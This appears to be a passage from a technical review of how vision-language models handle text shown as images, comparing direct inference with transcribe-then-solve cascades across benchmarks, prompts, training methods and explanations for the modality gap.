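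| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.42 | 77.65 | 77.44 | 80.10 | 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 91.48 | 89.45 | 89.98 | 89.84 | 0.39 |

The cascade's lead over direct inference depends more on the modality gap, the drop in a model's score from text to images, than on how well the model handles text. Llama 3.2 11B beats Molmo-7B by almost 11 points on gold transcripts, yet it gains more than twice as much from the cascade because it does much worse on images than on text. Qwen2.5-VL-72B loses only 2 points when it works from images, so the cascade can recover almost nothing. Ontalvilla and colleagues do not consider the cascade's 0.39-point lead with that model meaningful.

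Their claim that the cascade always outperforms direct inference holds for the averages but not for every set. The cascade scored higher in 32 of the 35 pairings of a model with a question set. On MATH-500, direct inference scored higher with Qwen2.5-VL-72B (77.2% to 75.8%) and with LLaVA 1.6-Vicuna-13B (3.2% to 1.6%), and the two designs tied at 61.8% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

The two deficits are seven and eight problems out of 500, so they could be due to chance. But reading errors also lowered scores most on MATH-500. Replacing the gold transcript with each model's own lowered the seven models' scores by an average of 6.4 points there, compared with 2.4 on GSM8K. Formulas are harder to copy than sentences, and Molmo-72B lost 17.4 points this way.

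### Five ways to give a model the same question

Sun and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, OpenAI's flagship at the end of 2025. They compared typed text, the two forms of direct inference (with the instruction typed or drawn in the image), one-call transcription and the cascade. The designs differed most on GSM8K, as these accuracies in per cent show:

| Model | Text | Image, typed instruction | Image only | One-call transcription | Cascade |
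|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.83 | 85.14 | 96.51 | 77.86 | 68.16 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.30 | 95.22 | 95.30 | 95.60 | 94.47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.07 | 4.47 | 94.92 | 66.41 | 96.13 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.56 | 39.58 | 30.71 | 56.94 | 94.77 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.01 | 49.51 | 42.53 | 73.92 | 87.87 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.48 | 20.24 | 24.79 | 20.09 | 20.17 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.79 | 4.93 | 8.11 | 75.89 | 55.12 |

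Compared with the image alone, the cascade adds 64 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and costs GPT-5.2 28 points. For InternVL3.5-8B, the choice hardly matters.

The same seven models also answered MMLU, ARC and GPQA (graduate-level science), making 28 model-benchmark pairings in all. The cascade beat the image alone in 20 of them, once by only 0.01 points. Its average lead was 6.1 points but its median was 1.3, because four very large gains raised the average. In the other 24 pairings, the cascade scored about one point lower on average.

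The result also depends on which form of direct inference the cascade is compared with. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 94.92% on GSM8K with the instruction in the image and 4.47% with the instruction typed. If each pairing uses the better of the two direct inference scores, the cascade scores higher in 14, lower in 13 and the same in one. Choosing the better score after seeing the results favours direct inference a little, but a developer could make the same choice with a small trial.

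GPT-5.2's drop on GSM8K is more plausibly due to a flaw in the procedure than to misreading. Misreading is unlikely because the model can evidently read print of this kind. Its cascade scored 97.18% on ARC, slightly above its text score. The flaw may be that the images included the instruction for formatting the answer, which a model can follow instead of transcribing the page. When Sun and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B transcribe questions in a handwriting font, 15 of 300 replies followed the instruction in the image. Such a reply leaves the solver with no question to solve. The same thing may have happened with GPT-5.2, but its scores alone can't confirm it.

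### Transcribing first in REST

Van Sprang and colleagues ran REST on 15 models. The share of questions that a model answered the same way in all three forms ranged from 6.6% for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 90.3%, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B was the most consistent open model at 84.7%. Most models were more accurate with text. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for instance, solved 79.4% of GSM-Symbolic (a variant of GSM8K) from text and 50.5% from images.

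Each model was then told to transcribe the image before solving, apparently in one call. The table shows the change in accuracy from ordinary direct inference, in percentage points. SoEBench is a set of 150 puzzles made of small systems of equations.

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM-Symbolic | SoEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | +1.2 | +1.1 | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.1 | −0.7 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
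| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | −3.5 | −2.5 | +0.4 | +10.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −5.0 | −2.1 | −0.4 | +2.7 |
| Phi-4 | +2.2 | +9.0 | +6.2 | −4.0 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | −13.1 | −12.8 | −3.4 | −1.3 |

Some of the smaller models' scores changed even more. InternVL3-2B fell from 33.3% to 9.3% on SoEBench, while Phi-3.5 rose from 37.9% to 57.0% on ARC. The scores of the two most consistent models changed by at most 1.3 points.

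Misreading is a poor explanation for the losses, because these scores include only questions that the model transcribed correctly in a separate call. InternVL3-2B transcribed every SoEBench puzzle without error.

### Prompts that ask for working

Qwen2.5-VL-7B took part in all three studies, and its scores on school word problems show how much the prompt matters:

| Study | Questions | Prompt | Text (%) | Image (%) | Own transcript (%) |
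|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | GSM8K | Put only the final answer in the answer tags | 19.48 | 24.79 | 20.17 |
| Ontalvilla and colleagues | GSM8K | Give your reasoning, then the answer | 85.14 | 79.45 | 83.85 |
| van Sprang and colleagues | GSM-Symbolic | Think step by step | 84.4 | 82.1 | 83.0 |

In the first row, the model fails most problems under every design, and direct inference scores highest. In the other two rows, it solves about four in five problems, and transcribing first scores slightly higher than direct inference. Sun and colleagues' prompt does not forbid working outside the tags, but several models wrote little or no working there.

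With such a prompt, the comparison partly measures which design happens to make a model write out its working. Pixtral-12B solved 3.79% of GSM8K from the original text and 55.12% from its own transcript of that text. A transcript can't be more accurate than the original, so better reading did not produce this gain. A difference in wording or layout probably led the model to show more of its working.

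Sun and colleagues also added the words "Please think step-by-step" to the GSM8K images. Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 30.71% to 86.96%, which cut the cascade's lead from 64 points to about 8. For InternVL3-8B, the lead shrank from 45 points to 17, and Pixtral-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B now scored higher with the image than with the cascade. They did not rerun the cascades with the same words, which might have improved some of those scores too.

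### One call or two

One-call transcription usually scores lower than a cascade. In Ontalvilla and colleagues' tests, it raised Llama 3.2 11B's average by 0.6 points over direct inference, while the cascade raised it by 19 points. Only the largest Qwen model did as well with one call as with two. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the cascade beat one-call transcription in 18 of 28 pairings.

This may explain part of the conflict between REST and earlier work by Chen and colleagues, in which a two-call method nearly doubled Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on rendered questions. Van Sprang and colleagues cite that result but find no consistent gain. If their models transcribed and solved in one call, though, the researchers tested the weaker method.

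A model built only for reading needs a second call to another model to solve the problem. Van Sprang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-OCR on its own. With the short prompt its developers recommend, it copied every SoEBench puzzle perfectly. With REST's longer transcription prompt, it produced no fully correct copy, and it answered none of the reasoning questions correctly.

### Limits on the length of the answer

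Researchers limit how many tokens a model may write, and the limit can determine which design scores higher. Sun and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens in most conditions and 4,096 for one-call transcription. Van Sprang and colleagues also allowed 1,024, but doubled the limit for SoEBench because the answers did not always fit. Lau and colleagues allowed 2,048. In their MATH-500 tests, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged nearly 1,000 tokens per answer, so a limit of 1,024 would have cut off many of its solutions.

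The 2025 contest at ImageCLEF, an annual evaluation campaign, used EXAMS-V, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in image form. *ContextDrift at ImageCLEF 2025 Multimodal Reasoning* describes the system that won the English and Bulgarian sections. Krazheva, Markova and colleagues (2025) varied the thinking budget, the number of tokens that Gemini 2.5 Flash could spend on reasoning before it answered. On the English validation questions, accuracy rose from 57.92% with 1,024 tokens to 78.96% with 8,192. Removing the limit brought no further gain overall and lowered accuracy in biology and chemistry.

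Krazheva and colleagues tested adding an OCR transcript to the prompt alongside the image. In matched English runs, the transcript changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by between −2.0 and +1.7 points, and the model's best Bulgarian score, 97.25%, came without one. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash, which does not reason before answering, gained much more, rising from 78.75% to 88.75% in Bulgarian and by up to 7.2 points in English.

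These runs don't isolate text-only images, since 91 of the 347 English questions and 59 of the 400 Bulgarian ones include a figure. *FAU at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar finding from a later entry, in which OCR text did not improve the results of the two strongest Qwen3-VL models on 528 open-ended questions.

### Fonts, resolution and colour

The look of the rendered text can also change the result, but findings on the effect of fonts differ. Van Sprang and colleagues rendered 1,085 MMLU questions in DejaVu Sans, Courier New and a cursive font. For most models, accuracy differed by no more than 2 points between fonts, and the largest difference was 5.3 points, for Phi-3.5. Sun and colleagues compared their default style with inverted colours, a monospaced font and a font that imitates handwriting. Accuracy changed by up to 38 points, and 38 of their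 60 comparisons were statistically significant.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the studies disagree because REST measures consistency and they measure accuracy. That can't be the whole explanation, since van Sprang and colleagues also found little effect of fonts on accuracy. Other differences between the studies seem more important:

- Only the handwriting font lowered accuracy on average in Sun and colleagues' tests, and REST's cursive font may be easier to read.
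- REST's font test uses only MMLU, whereas Sun and colleagues also include word problems and programming tasks.
- REST asks for step-by-step reasoning. Without that request, a small change in the image may determine whether a model writes any working.

With ordinary print, the font has little effect on average, but it can change one model's score on one set of questions by more than most cascades gain.

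Low resolution is a clearer problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed 94.3% of van Sprang and colleagues' questions perfectly at 200 dots per inch, but only 57.4% at 50. At the lower resolution, a cascade would therefore pass a faulty transcript to the solver for more than two questions in five, though many of the errors would be harmless. GPT-4o-mini's rate fell only from 96.9% to 93.5%. In Sun and colleagues' tests, most models kept their accuracy down to half the original resolution and then declined sharply, while the accuracy of InternVL3.5-8B, which adapts how it compresses each image, held steady throughout. Oddly, most of the models van Sprang and colleagues tested did better on red or yellow text than on black.

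The shape of the image can affect the two designs differently. When Lau and colleagues drew the MATH-500 problems as square images, direct inference lost between 2.3 and 4.9 points. The cascade lost about one point with three of the four models, so its lead grew. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, whose transcripts got noticeably worse, both designs lost about 5 points.

### How much a cascade can still gain

With step-by-step prompts and two separate calls, the cascade recovers part of the modality gap, between half and nine tenths of it for six of Ontalvilla and colleagues' seven models. A model with a small gap gains little and can score lower than with direct inference, because each transcription can introduce errors. Even under these conditions, the lead varies between studies, as it did for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MATH-500.

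The size of the gap therefore gives a rough ceiling on what a cascade can add. The table gives accuracies in per cent for the three newer models on which Lau and colleagues ran no cascades:

| Model | MATH-500, text | MATH-500, image | GPQA Diamond, text | GPQA Diamond, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.7 | 94.0 | 76.1 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.0 | 94.2 | 73.9 | 65.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.9 | 93.8 | 82.0 | 77.8 |

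A cascade with perfect transcripts would probably add two to three points on MATH-500 and four to ten on GPQA Diamond. The larger gaps on the harder questions suggest that the difference between the designs can be hard to see on an easy benchmark, where a model already answers nearly everything correctly. GPT-5.2, however, lost only about one point on a larger set of GPQA questions in Sun and colleagues' tests.

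Other recent work still finds large gaps. *When Prompts Become Pixels* (2026) moved questions from typed text into the image for 24 model-task pairs. Accuracy fell in every pair, by 17.8 points on average, although the base model could copy most of the questions exactly. The strongest current models may gain little from transcribing first, since transcripts gave such models little or no advantage in *VLMs Read Aloud*.

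The benefit of text also shrinks with model size on pages from real documents. In *Found but Not Read* (2026), adding extracted text to the page images helped Qwen3-VL less as the model grew from 2 to 8 billion parameters, though the 8-billion version still gained. On similar pages in *Text, Pixels, or Both?* (2026), inputs that included the page images beat OCR text alone on both document collections, although the OCR program was not among the best available.

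## Why can a model fail on an image it can transcribe?

A model can correctly transcribe the photographed line "Solve 2x² + 3 = 53" and still answer 25 when asked to solve it from the same photograph. Researchers explain this in several ways. The model may skip intermediate steps when a question arrives as an image. The image may not trigger the reasoning that the same words trigger as text. The model's internal representations of images and text may differ too much. Or its developers may never have trained it to read and reason within one task.

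The remedy also depends on the cause. If models fail only because they skip intermediate steps, users can ask them to write those steps out. Otherwise, developers have to retrain the models, or users have to keep using the transcribe-then-solve pipeline, which removes the image before the model starts solving.

### Answers without working

When a language model writes out its steps, each step becomes input for the next. A model that answers immediately has to do all its algebra before it produces the first token. Sun and colleagues argue that image input makes models answer immediately because their training relies on short answers to questions about pictures. The table gives average answer lengths in words and accuracies in per cent for the two models they studied most closely.

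| Model | Questions | Words, from text | Words, from image | Accuracy, from text | Accuracy, from image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | GSM8K | 121.5 | 3.7 | 93.56 | 30.71 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | MMLU | 38.7 | 7.7 | 78.44 | 71.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | ARC | 8.7 | 3.5 | 91.72 | 91.04 |
| InternVL3-8B | GSM8K | 131.4 | 142.0 | 78.01 | 42.53 |
| InternVL3-8B | MMLU | 4.8 | 122.3 | 59.83 | 33.93 |
| InternVL3-8B | ARC | 13.1 | 2.4 | 92.24 | 90.27 |

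Qwen3-VL-8B's results fit the explanation well. Its answers shrank most on GSM8K's word problems, where it lost 63 points. On MMLU it wrote a fifth as much and lost 7 points. On ARC it wrote only a few words in either form and lost less than a point.

InternVL3-8B is an exception. On GSM8K it wrote slightly more from images than from text, but its accuracy fell by 35 points. On MMLU it wrote 25 times as much from images, and its accuracy fell by 26 points. Sun and colleagues note that on MMLU this model often transcribes the image before answering, so the extra words may not be reasoning. The same may be true on GSM8K. Either way, output length is only a rough sign of how much a model reasons.

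The simplest way to test whether models fail because they skip the working is to ask for it. When the image included a request to think step by step, Qwen3-VL-8B recovered 56 of the 63 points it had lost on GSM8K relative to text, and InternVL3-8B recovered 28 of its 35. The request didn't change the models themselves, so Qwen3-VL-8B must already have been able to solve most of these problems from images. Both models still scored about 7 points lower than they did from text, and skipped working may not explain that remaining gap.

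### Training a model on its own solutions

Sun and colleagues also tried to remove the difference by training the model with a method they call self-distillation. The model first solves a set of training problems as text. The researchers keep the solutions that end in the correct answer, pair each with a picture of the same problem, and train the model to write that solution when given the picture. They used about 7,000 problems, and a run took two to three hours on one graphics processor.

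Training only the language model, through small sets of added weights, raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on GSM8K images from 30.71% to 92.72%, compared with 94.09% on text after the same training. Its average answer from an image grew from 3.7 to 109.9 words. Since the vision encoder was unchanged, its output must already have contained what the model needed to solve these problems.

Training only the vision encoder, with the language model unchanged, still brought accuracy to 85.29%. Training either part recovers most of the lost accuracy, so the comparison cannot show whether the vision encoder or the language model caused the failure. Training either one could perhaps break a habit of answering briefly, since altered image features might also prompt a longer answer.

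The method seems to transfer to other questions, but the gap between text and image accuracy is a misleading measure of transfer because it also shrinks when text accuracy falls. After training on GSM8K, Qwen3-VL-8B's gap on MMLU shrank from 7.4 to 2.8 points. Its image accuracy rose by only 1.7 points, and the rest of the change came from a 3-point fall in text accuracy. Training on MMLU itself reduced the gap to 0.5 points because text accuracy dropped from 78.44% to 72.20%.

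InternVL3-8B gained much more. Training on GSM8K raised its MMLU accuracy from 33.93% to 68.00% on images and from 59.83% to 75.16% on text, where its answers grew from about 5 words to 120. The training seems to have taught this model a general habit of writing out its reasoning, which helped with text questions too.

Sun and colleagues also kept the wrong solutions in the training set, which lowered the score by only 1.3 points. They infer that the structure of the reasoning matters more than its correctness. This is a weak test because Qwen3-VL-8B solves about 94% of such problems from text, so the unfiltered set would have contained few wrong solutions. Sun and colleagues describe their evidence for skipped working as correlational and intervention-based, and accept that other mechanisms may contribute.

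### Do the findings on answer length conflict?

Lau and colleagues reject answer length as the cause of the gap. On MATH-500, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote slightly more from images than from text, and their other three models wrote only 2 to 5% less, but all four were less accurate from images.

The measurements are compatible, probably because Lau and colleagues' prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning and Sun and colleagues' basic prompt does not. This is an inference, since neither group ran the other's prompt on its own questions. But the results are similar when the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 6.6 points lower on images than on text for GSM8K and 4.7 points lower for MATH-500.

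There seem to be two modality gaps. The first can be very large, but it appears when the model isn't asked to show its work and mostly disappears when it is. The second is about five points for this model and remains even when it writes full solutions. Sun and colleagues' claim that reluctance to reason drives the modality gap holds for the first gap. Lau and colleagues studied the second.

Training results suggest the same thing. Lau and colleagues used a method very close to self-distillation, training each model to write its own correct text solution from the image. This raised accuracy on MATH-500 images by 1.3 to 12.9 points, far less than the 62-point gain on GSM8K. Their models already wrote full solutions from images, so the training did not have to restore that habit.

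### Training on problems solved only from text

Lau and colleagues explain the second gap by proposing that what the language model receives from the encoder and projector may carry the right meaning without triggering the reasoning that the model learned from text. The model could then correctly transcribe the line as 2x² + 3 = 53 and still handle the equation less well than if someone had typed it.

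The TIGER method trains a model only on problems that it solves from text but fails from an image. To find them, TIGER starts from about 45,000 typed mathematics problems with checkable answers, turns each into an image, and has the model answer both forms. The selection leaves 1,586 to 4,043 problems per model, roughly 4 to 9% of the total.

The training itself is a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation. For each image, the model writes eight solutions. A solution earns 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. The program then compares each solution with the rest of its group:

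advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose that all eight solutions have the right format and two have the right answer. The two correct solutions get a reward of 1.0 and the other six get 0.1, so the average is 0.325 and the standard deviation is about 0.39. The correct solutions then have an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, and training makes solutions like the correct ones more likely. If all eight fail in the same way, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore strengthens what the model can already sometimes do from an image.

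Better general reasoning would also raise the scores, so Lau and colleagues ran a control that trained the model on the same problems as typed text. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 in per cent.

| Model | Text, before training | Image, before training | Image, after practice on text | Image, after practice on images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.1 | 37.3 | 40.2 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9 | 39.9 | 45.9 | 58.8 |
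| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5 | 70.9 | 79.3 | 82.4 |

Training on images helped every model more than training on text did, which supports the idea that the models lacked something specific to images. But training on text produced 8.4 of the 11.5 points gained by Qwen3-VL-8B, and a little under half of the average gain across all six benchmarks in this comparison. Comparing the trained models' image scores with their text scores from before training also makes the method look better than it is, because the trained models would probably do better on text as well. An image score above the old text score therefore does not show that the gap has closed.

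Selecting the problems accounted for only about half of the gain from gap-targeted training. When Lau and colleagues trained InternVL3.5-1B on random problems from the same collection, its accuracy on MATH-500 images rose by 6.7 points, compared with 12.6 for the selected problems.

Qwen3-VL-8B transcribed 484 of the 500 problems correctly both before and after training, but the number it solved from the image rose from 351 to 407. Training may still have made it read more carefully while solving, which a separate transcription call can't detect.

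The strongest evidence for the access explanation is that TIGER's gains transfer to other kinds of images. It trains models only on pictures of typed mathematics, yet it raised scores for all four models on all eight benchmarks with real figures, charts and photographs, by 0.6 to 11.3 points. On MathVerse, a set of geometry and other diagram problems, Qwen3-VL-8B gained 7 to 10 points on most versions of the questions. It gained 22 points on the version that puts the whole question into the image, where training on typed questions had added only 2. A failure to connect text in an image with reasoning should do the most harm on this version, although this version also most resembles the training pictures.

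### Transplanting the image representations

To find out what the training had changed, Lau and colleagues used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. They replaced the untrained model's internal representations of the image with those from the trained model, then let the untrained model write the answer.

The transplant raised accuracy on MATH-500 images from 70.9% to 75.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 59.2% to 63.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Both results are within half a point of the untrained models' scores on the typed problems, 75.5% and 63.8%. Raising Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy further, to 82.4%, required the trained language model. This fits the access explanation, because better image representations nearly closed the gap between image and text accuracy, and better reasoning then raised the scores further.

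The new representations could connect more easily with the model's reasoning, encode the symbols more clearly, or simply lead the model to work more carefully, and the transplant doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Representations from the model trained only on typed problems would have been a useful control, but Lau and colleagues report patches only from models trained on images.

They offer one more piece of internal evidence, which is weaker. They gave the model typed problems with and without a request for step-by-step reasoning, recorded its internal state each time, and found the main directions in which the two states differed. They then measured how much of the state for an image problem lies along those directions:

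activation = ‖P h‖ / ‖h‖

Here h is the model's state as a list of numbers, P h is its part along the chosen directions, and the bars mean length. Qwen3-VL-8B's average rose from 0.315 before training to 0.377 after TIGER, and problems with higher values were solved more often. But training on the model's own text solutions raised accuracy by 6.2 points while the measure rose only from 0.315 to 0.317, so a model can improve with almost no change in the measure. The directions also come from comparing prompts that do and don't ask for steps, so they may partly reflect whether the model is about to write out its working. That would bring this evidence closer to Sun and colleagues' explanation.

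### Images and text in different places

van Sprang and colleagues locate the trouble in the geometry of the representations. A model turns every token into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a direction in a space with many dimensions. Earlier work had found that images and text occupy different regions of this space. If the word "dog" and a picture of a dog lie far apart, the model may treat them differently even when they mean the same.

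To test this, the researchers took 1,000 labelled photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. They prepared each item as a photograph, as an image of the written label and as typed text, and averaged the model's representations over the tokens of each. They compared an image i with a text t by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

similarity = (i · t) / (‖i‖ ‖t‖)

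A model's score is the share of images whose most similar typed label is the correct one, measured at the layer where that share is highest. Among the open models, those with higher scores also gave the same answer more often when a question appeared as text, as an image and in mixed form. Images of written labels matched the typed labels better than photographs did.

The evidence is only a correlation across at most eleven models, which also differ in size and training. A larger model with better training data would probably match pictures to words better and answer more consistently, even if neither ability caused the other. A high matching score also shows that images and texts are arranged similarly, but gives little information about how far apart they are. A model could place all its images far from all its texts and still match every pair, as long as each image lies closer to its own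 label than to the others.

This explanation also allows for cases where a model does better with images than with text. On the equation puzzles of SoEBench, InternVL3-2B solved 33.3% from images and only 14.0% from text. That result is hard to explain if the model has a reasoning skill that it can easily use on text but not on images, whereas a difference between the two representations could favour either form.

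Van Sprang and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle the matter, which is to train a model so that its representations of the same content become more similar and see whether its answers become more consistent. The transplant by Lau and colleagues comes closest to this, because it changed the image representations and accuracy rose, but it doesn't show that the new representations are closer to those of typed text.

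### Reading and reasoning never practised together

Ontalvilla and colleagues note that developers usually take a language model that already reasons, connect a vision encoder to it, and then train the combination on visual tasks such as reading text. The resulting model can read and reason but may have had little practice reasoning about text it reads from images. Ontalvilla and colleagues use the term skill composition for combining learned skills in ways that training did not cover, and they measure its failure by how much the cascade outperforms direct inference.

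Their comparison of models fits the idea. On rendered text, the two LLaVA models and Llama 3.2 gained far more from the cascade than the Molmo and Qwen2.5-VL models did. Molmo's training data includes mathematics problems shown in images, and Qwen2.5-VL's includes invoices, forms and tables, so these models may have been trained on the combination that the test requires. But they differ from the others in many more ways, so the comparison of seven models can only suggest a cause.

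Results for counting objects in photographs are similar. Qwen2.5-VL-7B counted correctly 65.9% of the time in direct inference and 70.5% when it first located the objects and then counted them in a separate call. Molmo-7B did far better in direct inference, with 58.6% correct compared with 24.6% using separate calls. It is bad at counting items in a list, and Ontalvilla and colleagues suggest that its developers trained it to count objects in photographs as a single task.

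They tried two remedies, which both narrowed the gap but did not close it. A prompt that spelled out the two steps helped, but it had to be rewritten for each task. Fine-tuning meant to encourage the model to combine the steps also helped, and the improvement carried over somewhat to other cases. Lack of practice is therefore probably part of the cause, and some of the gap may have remained because the fine-tuning was too limited to make up for it.

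This explanation concerns how a model was trained, while the other three (skipped working, poor access and distant representations) describe the results of that training. A model that has never practised reasoning from images could show all three. In the control experiment with TIGER, practice on typed problems improved reasoning, but practice on images of the same problems improved it more, which supports this view.

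### Long reasoning and the fading image

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) found in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* that more written reasoning, which has seemed to help so far, can also reduce accuracy. They tested three vision-language models trained to reason at length. They interrupted the reasoning at various points, such as the end of a sentence, and made the model answer immediately.

Accuracy rose during the first part of the reasoning, then levelled off and sometimes fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two benchmarks that depend heavily on visual detail, it ended more than two points below its peak. When the researchers had GPT-5 sort the wrong answers of one model, Vision-R1, it attributed 55% to misperception and 33% to faulty logic.

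Many of the misperceptions disappeared when the model stopped earlier. Tian and colleagues give the recoverable share as 32.35% and call it the majority of the perception errors. Both statements are true if 32.35% is a share of all errors, because perception errors make up 55.23% of the total and 59% of them would then be recoverable. But they counted an error as recoverable if the model gave the right answer at any earlier stop, which they call a loose measure. A model that guessed independently among four options at each of five stops would be right at least once 76% of the time.

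They attribute the decline to what they call visual forgetting. In one of their examples, the share of the model's attention that goes to the image tokens falls almost to zero as the reasoning proceeds. Some of this fall is expected, because the image tokens make up a smaller share of the context as the model writes more. With 1,000 image tokens and 100 text tokens, evenly spread attention would give the image 91% at first and 48% after the model had written another 1,000 tokens, which is still far above zero.

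Two interventions support the explanation. The researchers either repeated the image at four points in the reasoning or inserted a sentence such as "I have to look back". Both immediately raised attention to the image and reduced the late decline. Repeating the image worked better and ended about 1.5 points above ordinary reasoning. The researchers also trained a model with rewards for correctly judging simple claims about the image at several points in its reasoning. This model beat strong competitors by an average of 2 to 4%.

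Forgetting probably matters less for plain text than for pictures, because a model that restates the equation in its first lines can work from those lines afterwards. Consistent with this, the decline was smaller on MathVerse and LogicVista, whose images are simpler. Lau and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen3-VL-8B on its own text solutions. This reduced the model's attention to images, but its score on rendered mathematics still rose by 6 points. Its score on EMMA, which requires reasoning about pictures in science and coding, fell from 30.6% to 24.1%.

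Asking for longer reasoning can therefore help with a photographed word problem and hurt with a detailed chart. It also leaves less room for any transcript, because both count toward the same output limit.

### Telling the explanations apart

Training on images paired with worked solutions produces the largest gains, but these gains don't help us choose between the explanations, because the training should help under each of them. It teaches a model to show its working, gives it practice in reading and reasoning together, and probably changes its image representations.

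Experiments that change less are more informative. Lau and colleagues report two, both using prompts that request step-by-step reasoning. In one, the prompt also told the model to describe the image in detail before solving the problem. In the other, the model received the typed problem along with the image. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 in per cent.

| Model | Text | Image | Image, describe first | Image and typed problem |
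|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.07 | 37.27 | 37.53 | 43.20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.87 | 39.93 | 52.13 | 43.27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.80 | 58.27 | 57.93 | 61.73 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.53 | 70.87 | 71.16 | 73.07 |

Describing the image first closed the whole gap for Qwen2.5-VL-3B without retraining, but made no difference for the other three models.

The simple access explanation does not fully account for the last column. Adding the typed problem to the image raised scores by 2 to 6 points, but all four models stayed 2 to 8 points below their scores on text alone. If the only trouble were that image content fails to reach the model's reasoning, the typed problem should have restored the full text score. The image itself seems to interfere, perhaps by drawing attention from the text or by making the model treat the question as a visual one. The wording may also contribute, since the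 prompt introduced the typed problem as a description of the image.

Skipped working is the easiest explanation to isolate. An evaluator would give one model the same problems as text and as images, with and without a request for steps, and record the length of each answer. If asking for steps narrows the gap in accuracy between text and images, the part that disappears is due to skipped working. This experiment would combine the prompts of Sun and colleagues with those of Lau and colleagues.

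To investigate the rest of the gap, the evaluator could show the model the image with the first few lines of its own correct solution to the typed problem, and ask it to finish. If the model does as well as it does from text, its difficulty lies in starting a sound solution from the image. If it still does worse, the image is interfering with the later steps, and removing it, as the cascade does, should help more than any prompt.

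## Does transcribing first help with long documents?

For a photographed equation, everything the model needs is in one line and the answer is one number. With a long document, a model can read every page correctly and still leave much of the content out of its answer, or miss the one passage a question depends on. Transcribing first could help with both problems, because the second call works from text and only has to produce the answer. But it also takes many more calls, and the model can no longer look at the pages when it answers.

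### Reviews of recordings and papers

Li and Shi tested whether transcribing first helps, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that accepts audio as well as images. They asked it for reviews that were complete and faithful to the source. Eleven of their 21 cases use recordings of 26 to 85 minutes, such as lectures, panels and meetings. The other ten use papers of 9 to 176 pages, given to the model as page images. Seven of the papers are old NASA reports and three are review articles from 2026.

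Gemini wrote each review twice, once by direct inference and once through a cascade in which it was both reader and solver. GPT-5.4, the judge, extracted about fifty separate facts from a reference transcript of each source, checked which of them each review contained, and listed the review's unsupported claims. A review's coverage is the share of these facts that it contains.

In one case, a 42-minute talk by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the direct review contained 32 of 51 facts and 13 unsupported claims. For example, Karpathy put typical vocabulary sizes at "a couple ten thousand tokens", but the review gave "around 10,000". The review written from the transcript contained 49 facts and 3 unsupported claims.

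Over all 21 cases, the cascade raised coverage by an average of 0.118, from about 65% to 77%, and reduced unsupported claims by 3.86 per review. But nearly all of the gain in coverage came from the recordings, as the averages for each kind of source show:

| Source | Cases | Coverage, direct (%) | Coverage, cascade (%) | Unsupported claims, direct | Unsupported claims, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
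| Recordings | 11 | 61.8 | 84.1 | 11.5 | 5.3 |
| Papers as page images | 10 | 69.0 | 69.3 | 13.3 | 12.0 |

On the papers, the cascade raised coverage in six cases and lowered it in four. Li and Shi treat differences of up to 4 percentage points as noise, which leaves four gains and three losses. The largest loss was on a 42-page report about vibration, where coverage fell from 66% to 49%. Single runs are also unreliable. On an article about solar cells, the loss shrank from 16 points to 6 when the researchers averaged five runs.

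Claude Opus 4.7 gave similar results on six of the NASA reports. Its direct reviews already covered at least 90% of the facts, and the cascade barely changed average coverage. With the cascade, the model made fewer unsupported claims on five reports and many more on the sixth.

### Why a single call drops content

The model's transcripts contained 361 of the 362 facts that its direct reviews had left out, or 99.7%. Li and Shi conclude that the model perceives the content and loses it while writing. However, the same model also wrote the reference transcripts from which the judge took its facts. If it misreads a number the same way each time, the error appears in both transcripts and the check can't detect it. This result shows that the model can write these facts out when asked, but not that it read the source correctly.

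Their explanation, which they call "generation under load", is that a single call has to take in the source, decide what matters and write a long review, and these jobs compete for one output. A hard limit on length is rarely the problem. The single call could write up to 65,000 tokens, but the reviews whose length they report were between about 1,300 and 3,300 words. The model seems to stop after a short review.

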